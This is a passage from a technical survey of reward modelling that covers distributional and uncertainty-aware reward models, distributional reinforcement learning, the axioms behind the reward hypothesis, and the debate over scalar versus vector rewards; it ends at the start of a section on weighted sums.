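The *teacher*, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning about an image and then assigns a probability $q(s)$ to each score $s$. The reward is the mean score, $\mu=\sum_s s\,q(s)$. If the model wrote its score as text instead, it could give a 4 to two images whose means are 3.8 and 4.2, and both would get the same reward. In the experiments, the mean gave better results than the score read from the text.

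Several signals train the teacher at once. For each image it samples several pieces of reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a mean close to the human rating $\hat s$:

$$r=1-\frac{|\mu-\hat s|}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} .$$

A similar reward compares the gap between the scores of two images for the same prompt with the gap between their human ratings. Jin and colleagues preferred this to a Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing two scores apart even after the gap is large enough. Two supervised losses then train the score distribution directly by raising the probability of the human rating and reducing errors in the score gaps.

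A *student* with 9 billion parameters learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution without writing any reasoning, by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. On an internal test set, the teacher matched human preferences on 89.6% of pairs and the student on 88.6%. A model of the student's size trained by the teacher's method reached 84.0% and needed about 750 tokens of output per image, compared with one for the student. The experiments don't include a student trained only on the teacher's mean, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the rest of the distribution.

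Jin and colleagues also used the student as a reward for training an image generator. Its mean score is a differentiable function of the image, so they could send gradients back through it into the generator, which the policy gradient can't do. In comparisons over 400 prompts, people preferred the optimised generator more often than the original, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points.

None of these results test the width of the distribution. Jin and colleagues describe the width as the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores, and say they did not observe a spread of annotators' scores for each training image. Each test image had several human ratings, but the evaluation compared only their average with the model's mean.

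### Fitting a distribution to comparisons

Most preference data for language models consist of comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn a distribution from them, the *ordinal probabilistic reward model* (OPRM). Its prompt asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9. OPRM takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the nine digits as its next token, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the result as $p(s\mid x,y)$. The probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ is the probability that a score drawn for $y_w$ exceeds one drawn for $y_l$:

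$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p(s\mid x,y_w)\sum_{s'<s}p(s'\mid x,y_l).$$

Training maximises the probability of the observed choices. This shifts the winner's probability towards a reward of 9 and the loser's towards 1, but leaves it unclear what a 6 means. An optional stage uses labels to teach the model to concentrate its probability on 1–3 for "bad", 4–6 for "normal" and 7–9 for "good".

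The 32-billion-parameter version of OPRM averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Training the same model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of OPRM's loss lowered its scores by 1.1–2.1%. This difference is a better measure of the distribution's contribution because the underlying model is the same. The final reward is again the mean of the distribution. Using the most probable rating instead lowered scores by 8.7–17.5%, largely because it produced many ties.

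*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence or of disagreement among annotators. The formula can also favour width because it counts a response as winning only when its rating is strictly higher. Suppose everyone finds two responses equally good and chooses between them by flipping a coin. If OPRM rates both at exactly 5, neither has any chance of beating the other, and the loss is infinite. Spreading each response's probability evenly over the nine ratings raises its chance of winning to 4/9. Training thus favours a wide distribution even though all the raters agree and the model has nothing left to learn about the pair.

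### What comparisons reveal about the spread

Comparing A with B doesn't show which has the wider spread, because half of the raters prefer A and half prefer B, just as they might split over two copies of A. Comparing each with a third response, C, which everyone rates at 0.7, reveals a difference, because everyone prefers C to A but only half prefer C to B. With enough alternatives, comparisons therefore carry information about spread.

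*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives a strong result of this kind from economic theory. When people in a population choose between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and each choice maximises expected utility under some utility function, the choice frequencies fit at most one distribution of these functions. This holds even if we only observe how often people choose one fixed lottery over each of the others. Preference datasets for language models don't cover alternatives this systematically, and their raters may make mistakes.

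Even with many responses, comparisons leave the scale of the spread open. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$ for each response. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every mean changes none of these probabilities, but neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. The data therefore can't determine whether a given standard deviation is 0.1 or 10. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem for a Bradley-Terry model whose noise varies by prompt. A reward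 gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 predicts a 73% preference, as does a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2. Since the scale can change from one prompt to the next, the model can't establish which prompts have noisier answers.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two additional labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $q_k$ is the probability of exceeding $t_k$ and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

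$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1 .$$

If a response has a 69% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.3 and a 31% chance of exceeding one of 0.7, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4. Probabilities of 98% and 2% give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.1. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But the threshold labels in those experiments came from other reward models or language-model judges. The proof assumes that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same distribution of quality. If a judge's scores vary less than people's opinions do, the labels will set the scale at the wrong value.

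Knowing the width would still not explain it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous comparisons in which annotators must pick a winner can't distinguish between noise, lasting disagreement and reluctance to choose. An even split could arise in three ways:

- every annotator chooses at random;
- half of the annotators always choose one response, and the other half always choose the other;
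- nobody has a preference, but the interface forces everyone to pick.

Asking the same annotator twice identifies lasting disagreement. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two different annotators give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, the variance of the annotators' average answers is

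$$2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

When annotators choose at random, $D_{\text{diff}}$ and $D_{\text{same}}$ are both one half and the variance is 0. When they have fixed and opposite preferences, $D_{\text{diff}}$ is one half, $D_{\text{same}}$ is 0, and the variance is 1. Letting annotators abstain identifies those with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary answers to each question plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to abstain. This is far more data than the single rating per image that Jin and colleagues describe as usual.

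Economists have long faced this problem. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that random variation in utility can represent errors of perception, passing changes of taste or differences between people, and that assumptions about its distribution can determine a study's conclusions. It cites a dataset that favours alternatives to expected utility theory if the variation is assumed to be the same for every choice, but gives no reason to abandon the theory if the variation can differ between choices.

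### Measuring what the reward model does not know

The reward model's ignorance requires a different measurement. The usual method is to train several models on the same data and see where their scores diverge, since all of them fit what the data establish. *RewardUQ* compares four versions of this idea:

- an *ensemble* of small networks, all using the features of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters that modify the whole language model;
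- *dropout*, which disables random parts of one network and repeats the prediction;
- a Bayesian calculation for a single linear layer, which gives high uncertainty to responses whose features the training comparisons covered poorly.

Comparisons fix scores only up to an added constant, so two members of an ensemble could agree on every comparison while one scores every response 3 points higher than the other. The standard deviation of their scores would then indicate uncertainty even though the members agree. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

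Each method produces an interval around the predicted reward. A preference counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and the main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The experiments used three training datasets and base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the methods that needed more compute were tested only up to 4 billion. No method was consistently best, though the Bayesian layer led in most settings and did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The base model mattered more than the method. Methods that relied on frozen features did much better when the features came from an existing reward model than from a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

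*RewardUQ* excludes reinforcement learning, so its results don't establish which estimate is most useful for penalising uncertain rewards during training. It also assumes that each response has one true reward and that all the randomness in people's answers arises when they choose, so any spread in the reward represents only uncertainty about its true value. Fang and colleagues' normal distributions instead attribute part of the randomness in people's answers to the reward itself.

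### Distributional reinforcement learning

*Distributional reinforcement learning* concerns the spread of returns under a policy. It predates distributional reward models for language, and researchers developed it largely on video games. Ordinary methods learn the expected return $Q(s,a)$ through the *Bellman equation*, which relates it to the value of the next state and action:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')\big].$$

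*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) replaces the expected return with the random return $Z(s,a)$ and obtains the *distributional Bellman equation*:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R+\gamma\,Z(S',A').$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side is random because the reward, the next state, the next action and everything that follows can vary. For example, suppose an action earns 0.2 and leads to a state from which the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With $\gamma=0.9$, the return of the action is 0.2 or 1.1 with equal probability.

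A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so the algorithms approximate it. The *categorical* algorithm, C51, fixes 51 evenly spaced values and learns their probabilities. For each update, it multiplies the next state's values by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed values, so C51 splits each result's probability between the two nearest ones. Suppose the fixed values were only 0, 0.5 and 1, and the update gave returns of 0.2 and 1.1, each with probability 0.5. C51 would move 60% of the probability at 0.2 to 0 and 40% to 0.5, which preserves the mean. It would move the probability at 1.1 to 1, because 1.1 is outside the range. The network then learns the resulting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 with a cross-entropy loss.

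The *quantile* algorithm instead fixes the probabilities, for example ten values with a probability of 10% each, and learns the values. It uses the same kind of loss as Dorka's reward model, but its targets are the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the network's own predictions for the next state, rather than values from a dataset.

Both algorithms normally choose the action with the highest mean, so an agent that has learned the distributions of A and B perfectly is still indifferent between them. The approximations can also distort the mean. In the categorical example it is 0.6 instead of the true 0.65, because of the return that fell outside the range. Quantiles can miss rare events. If an action returns 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, ten evenly spaced quantiles are all 0, and the agent will prefer a guaranteed 0.5 to this action, whose mean is 1. *Statistics and Samples in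 Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a five-state task in which such errors make both algorithms choose the worse action.

Even so, C51 did much better on many Atari games than an algorithm that learned only expected values. The improvement most plausibly comes from how neural networks learn, because the distributional Bellman equation alone can't explain it. Taking the mean of both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation, so an algorithm that stores its estimates in a table and preserves means at every update makes the same choices as one that learns only expected values.

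*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists three proposed explanations for why learning distributions can help. Distributions may make predictions less variable, so that the policy switches less often between actions with similar values. They may give the network a more stable target. Predicting them also requires the network to predict more about the future, and the features it develops may help it estimate the mean. Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, support the second explanation. They find that learning the distribution makes optimisation steadier and faster if the approximation of the distribution suits the environment.

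The loss function is one mechanism for this. With a squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so one surprising return can cause a very large update. C51 uses cross-entropy on 51 outputs that are converted to probabilities. The gradient for each output before conversion is the difference between its predicted and target probabilities, which never exceeds 1. OPRM and Z-Reward also train on probabilities and then use only the mean, so their gains over scalar training may have a similar cause. If so, a distributional reward model can score better on benchmarks even when the spread of its predictions is a poor measure of chance, ignorance or disagreement.

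## Which preferences a single number can represent

Vector rewards and reward distributions contain more information than a scalar reward, but maximising them may still be equivalent to maximising a single number. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the system receives. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

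Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. Their argument has four premises:

1. A goal is a ranking of *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent might go through. Because chance affects what happens, the goal must also rank gambles over histories.
2. One policy is better than another if it leads to a better gamble over histories. In tasks that never end, it must do so at every time step from some point on.
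3. The ranking obeys four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They guarantee that every history has a utility and that better gambles have higher expected utility.
4. The ranking obeys a fifth axiom, about time. It guarantees that the utility is a sum of rewards, each of which depends on a single step.

In this sense, a reward represents a goal only if both give the same ranking of all policies, not just the same best policy.

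### The four axioms and the utility they imply

$A\succsim B$ means that gamble $A$ is at least as good as gamble $B$, and $A\sim B$ means that they are equally good. The gamble $pA+(1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$ | The goal ranks every pair of gambles, though it may rank them equal |
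| Transitivity | If $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$ | Preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | $A\succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$, for $0<p<1$ | Mixing both gambles with the same alternative, in the same proportion, never changes their order |
| Continuity | If $A\succsim B\succsim C$, then $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$ for some $p$ | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in between |

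The *von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem* states that a ranking obeys these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A\succsim B\iff u(A)\ge u(B),\qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i).$$

Numerical utilities can be derived from a ranking that contains only comparisons. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Suppose someone likes the apple best and the chocolate least, and the apple is assigned a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. By continuity, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the apple, the banana's utility is 0.6. By independence, the gamble can replace the banana inside any larger gamble without changing the larger gamble's value. An even chance of banana or chocolate is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the apple and otherwise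 chocolate, which matches its expected utility of 0.3. Every gamble can be reduced in this way to a probability of getting the best outcome, so one number per gamble is enough to rank them.

The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

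A utility scores a whole history, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step. If step $t$ follows history $h$, its reward can always be defined as the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. The rewards of an episode then add up to the utility of the whole episode, so the four axioms are enough for a scalar reward. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, which an agent or designer may be unable to store, whereas a *Markov* reward depends only on the current step.

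The fifth axiom, *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*, closes this gap. Let $t\cdot A$ be gamble $A$ with step $t$ added at the beginning. The axiom requires that for each step there is a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A .$$

Take the utility of both sides, multiply by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearrange:

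$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. Now let $B$ be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then $t\cdot B$ is just the step $t$, and calling its utility $r(t)$ gives

$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

Applying this equation at each step turns the utility into a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The *Markov Reward Theorem* of Bowling and colleagues, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, states that such a reward can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all five axioms. The preferences also determine how much future rewards are discounted, if at all, and this discount can differ from step to step.

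A robot's goal of fetching exactly one coffee violates the fifth axiom but obeys the other four. At the start, fetching a coffee is better than doing nothing, but afterwards doing nothing is better. To pursue this goal, the robot only needs to remember whether it has already fetched one.

### Absolute priorities: dropping continuity

The designer of a self-driving taxi may consider a crash so bad that no saving of time justifies any increase in its probability. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this axiom *safety first*. It contradicts continuity, which requires some mixture of a fast safe trip and a crash to be exactly as good as a slow safe trip. Under safety first, no such mixture exists, because the mixture is worse than the slow trip if there is any chance of a crash and better if there is none.

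The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s what remains without continuity. Rankings that obey the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but the utility may be a vector, and the comparison is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The first component decides, the second matters only if the first is tied, and so on. Under safety first, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two components are enough:

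$$u(o)=\begin{cases}(0,\,u'(o)) & \text{if outcome } o \text{ is safe},\\ (-1,\,0) & \text{if it is unsafe},\end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes. A gamble with probability $\alpha$ of safety and expected utility $m$ when safe has the utility vector $(\alpha-1,\ \alpha m)$. Any rise in $\alpha$ outweighs any change in $m$.

A large penalty for crashing is a natural substitute, but how large it must be depends on the risks the taxi will face. If a shortcut saves ten minutes and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the penalty must exceed 10 million minutes to rule it out. If the added chance is one in a billion, the penalty must exceed 10 billion minutes. No finite penalty is large enough for every case. In a known environment with finitely many choices, however, some finite penalty is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar may suffice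 when the environment is known and fixed.

In a sequence of events, their two-component utility follows a rule much like the Markov Reward Theorem's. If event $e$ doesn't end the sequence and $\tau$ is what follows it,

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\;(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

Since $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, an unsafe ending cancels all reward earned before it.

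Few designers would want the priority to be this strict. If a taxi can lower its crash risk by staying in the garage, putting safety first keeps it there permanently. The second component also matters only when two risks are exactly equal, which rarely happens when a neural network estimates them. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that can't be traded off, and that such aims may be less common in practice.

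### Missing and circular preferences: dropping completeness and transitivity

Completeness requires a designer to prefer one of any two options or judge them equally good; having no view isn't allowed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every goal can meet this requirement. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length. The economist Robert Aumann criticised the axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of the person whose preferences it describes, and developed a utility theory without it.

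Pareto dominance is an incomplete ranking of this kind. Suppose policy A scores 8 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, while policy B scores 4 and 7. Neither dominates the other, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, any policy better than A would also be better than B, and a policy that scores 8.1 and 3 dominates only A.

No scalar can reproduce this pattern, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. A weighted sum with positive weights agrees with Pareto dominance wherever one option dominates another, but it also ranks A against B. Training uses that extra ranking in the same way as the rankings the designer chose.

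Circular preferences are harder to defend, and Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal has them. But a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all their choices would give the three responses equal scores and so predict an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

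### Constraints on averages: dropping independence

In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximizes the average of one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows with a small example that such goals can violate independence. In the example, an agent chooses between actions L and R twice, which gives four possible histories.

| History | Total of $r_1$ | Total of $r_2$ |
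|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the average of $r_1$ while keeping the average of $r_2$ at zero or above. Any gamble that meets the constraint is better than any gamble that breaks it.

| Gamble | Average $r_1$ | Average $r_2$ | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: RL or RR, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: always LL | 1 | −1 | No |
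| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the constraint. Mixing each with RR reverses the order, because RR's surplus of $r_2$ makes up for LL's deficit. The value of LL therefore depends on what else might have happened.

Constraints can violate continuity too. A is better than an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the constraint but earns no $r_1$, and that gamble is better than always LR, which breaks the constraint. Mixing even a little LR into A also breaks the constraint, so no mixture of A and LR is exactly as good as the gamble in between. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, but by their own table RR meets the constraint. The example works with LR.)

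The best policy in this problem randomises, producing RR half of the time and LL or RL otherwise. No scalar reward for histories can make this mixture strictly best, because its expected reward is an average of the rewards of its parts, so at least one part must do as well by itself. Penalising $r_2$ with a Lagrange multiplier as the weight can at best make the agent indifferent between LL, RL and RR. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast constrained problems like this one with lexicographic goals, which violate only continuity. Under mild conditions on discounting, lexicographic goals still have a policy that is optimal from every starting state, never randomises and does not depend on the past, whereas constrained problems can lack one.

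The usual defence of independence is that possibilities that didn't happen shouldn't matter. If a coin flip decides between LL and RR and selects LL, the designer can no longer count on RR's surplus and would now rather switch to A. The plan that looked best before the flip now looks wrong, even though nothing surprising has happened.

This defence is weaker when the average describes real events. If a thousand taxis share a limit on emissions, one car's surplus offsets another's deficit. A designer can then treat the whole fleet's year as one history and give a very low utility to every history whose total emissions exceed the limit. The resulting preferences obey independence.

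Many people's choices also violate independence. Abel and colleagues cite the *Allais paradox*, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Removing an 89% chance of \$1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance too. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave in pursuing them. This defends the theorem as an account of goals, but a reward model learns from people's actual choices, which can still violate independence.

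### When memory is enough

Some goals obey the first four axioms and violate only the fifth. Suppose a designer values a total reward of $G$ at $\sqrt G$, so each extra point is worth less than the one before. The agent can choose between 1 point for certain and an even chance of 3 points or none.

| Total so far | Value of the certain point | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sqrt{1}=1$ | $\tfrac12\sqrt0+\tfrac12\sqrt3=0.87$ |
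| 9 | $\sqrt{10}=3.16$ | $\tfrac12\sqrt9+\tfrac12\sqrt{12}=3.23$ |

The agent should refuse the gamble when its total is 0 and accept it when its total is 9, so it needs access to the total. If the state includes the total (a method called state augmentation), the scalar reward $\sqrt{G_{\text{new}}}-\sqrt{G_{\text{old}}}$ represents the goal exactly.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes goals that have the same problem but involve no chance or risk. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts a policy only if it chooses a different action in each. In the second state, the action the agent didn't choose in the first must therefore earn more. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't ensure this, but one that also depends on the previous action can.

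Bowling and colleagues use a penalty on variance to make the same point about risk. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The goal is to maximize the mean return minus four times its variance.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Mean − 4 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
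| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward defined on the original states produces it. If the state also records the first reward, a scalar reward for choosing the opposite produces that policy.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and say that augmenting the state overcomes it. That is true for the best policy, but the ranking by mean and variance also violates independence, and adding memory to the state doesn't fix that. A certain return of 2 ranks above a certain return of 1. If each is mixed equally with a certain return of 1, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.5, while the second still scores 1. The penalty is as large for unexpected gains as for unexpected losses, which is why the best policy in the table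 throws away a point after a lucky start.

"Not Markov" and "not scalar" are therefore different limits. If a goal violates only the fifth axiom, a scalar reward can represent it once the state includes enough history. If it violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, no scalar reward can match the whole ranking, however much history the state includes.

### Multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks

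The axioms are hard to check for a particular task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive more usable conditions for three kinds of task. Like Bowling and colleagues, they require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If only the optimal policy had to be right, any deterministic policy that ignores the past could be made optimal by rewarding the actions it takes. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker standard because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. They keep the states, actions and discount factor fixed, which rules out adding memory.

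In a *multi-objective* task, the ranking of policies depends on several expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markov reward can represent it only if a weighted sum of the original rewards, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, does. This excludes four natural goals, except in cases where they reduce to something simpler:

- maximising the objectives in strict order of priority;
- maximising whichever objective is doing worst;
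- reaching as many thresholds as possible;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

For example, suppose two policies have expected returns of (8, 0) and (0, 8). Each policy's lowest expected return is 0, so a scalar reward for the second goal in the list must give both policies the same expected scalar return. Flipping a coin to choose between them must then give that same scalar return. But the coin flip has expected returns of (4, 4), so its lowest expected return is 4 instead of 0.

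Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result about groups by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each member of a group has a utility, the group as a whole has one too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the components of a vector reward stand for different people, using a scalar reward that is indifferent whenever all of them are commits the designer to some weighting of those people.

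A *risk-sensitive* task replaces the return $G$ with a curved function of it, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns satisfy $G_1=b\,G_2+a$ for some positive $b$. Since this allows only shifting and scaling, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard utility functions for risk aversion. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications use, but the result may also hold for smaller values.

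The theorem covers all trajectories, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that it can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. Text generation has this shape because the state contains the prompt and everything written so far. If a language model gets a single reward for its whole response, any function of that reward is also a reward. So is a non-linear function of several scores for one response, such as the lowest score. However, ranking policies by the lowest of their *average* scores still has no scalar equivalent.

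Skalse and Abate introduce a new class of *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start" is an example, because the agent can obey it without ever returning. For any one environment, an ordinary reward can represent such a task by penalising each state from which return is impossible. No single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limit, because identifying the states to penalise requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. They also think such tasks have practical value, since an agent that avoids states from which danger is close may be safer than one that avoids only danger itself, if its simulator underestimates the risks. The obstacle differs from the one in multi-objective tasks,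 because the reward is still a single number but is difficult to write down before anyone knows how the environment works.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for instance, would have to learn to recognise utensils, remember where they are and persuade children to make less mess. This claim is different from the reward hypothesis, though Sutton co-wrote the paper. The reward is a scalar, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases whose solutions don't usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also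 covers them.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward maximisation may explain some abilities, such as imitation, but reject the restriction to scalar rewards. The disagreement is older than either paper. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that after their 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

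Sutton's remark is defensible for a designer whose preferences obey the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because the utility already determines every trade-off and the objectives are only its inputs. The remark is wrong about strict priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues use as a counterexample, about constraints on averages, and about preferences that leave some options unranked. Silver and colleagues' statement about risk is also only partly right. A scalar reward can represent a risk-averse utility if the state records the return so far, but by Skalse and Abate's theorem it generally can't otherwise.

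Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Vamplew and colleagues base their claim on counting a scalar as a vector with one component. But which theory is more general also depends on the rule that an algorithm for vector rewards needs for trading off the components. If that rule is an expected utility, the scalar formulation can express the same goals.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, social contact and relief from pain. Pain needs an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. One brain region may convert these drives to a common scale, but their relative weights change with context. This is better evidence about how animals learn than about what a scalar can represent. A scalar reward can depend on the state, including how hungry the animal is, so it can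 give food a higher value before a meal than after it.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's practical arguments are stronger. They grant that a designer can add up each objective over an episode, apply a non-linear function to the totals and give the agent the result as a single reward at the end. The agent then has only that late reward to learn from, and it still needs the running totals in its state. It can maximise the average utility of its episodes, but not the utility of its average returns across episodes. If the designer's preferences change, it has to learn a new policy, whereas an agent that receives the separate components can learn policies for different preferences in advance. They acknowledge that multi-objective learning usually takes more computation, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives.

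Safety is another part of the disagreement. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They want separate rewards for safety and ethics. A scalar reward could also include a safety term, so their case depends on whether designers find separate rewards easier to get right. As evidence, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley cite their own work on avoiding side effects, in which tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much longer on some problems than tuning a multi-objective one.

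Later replies have questioned more than how many components a reward should have. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to reward maximisation itself as an explanation of intelligence. He traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested agent of economic theory, and argues that it overlaps substantially with a radical version of behaviourism. A vector reward would not address that objection. Abel, who also worked on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, takes a milder position with Ho and Harutyunyan (2024). They credit the reward hypothesis with many of the field's best results, but want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals and to know which preferences they leave out when they write a scalar reward.

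## Weighted sums of rewards

The simplest way to turn a vector reward into one number is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results:

$$r_w(s,a)=w_1r_1(s,a)+\dots+w_dr_d(s,a).$$

The weights are normally non-negative and sum to 1. Skalse and Abate proved that no trade-off between expected returns other than a weighted sum has an equivalent scalar Markov reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain models, describes linear functions as by far the most popular way to scalarise several objectives.

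### Why it is the default

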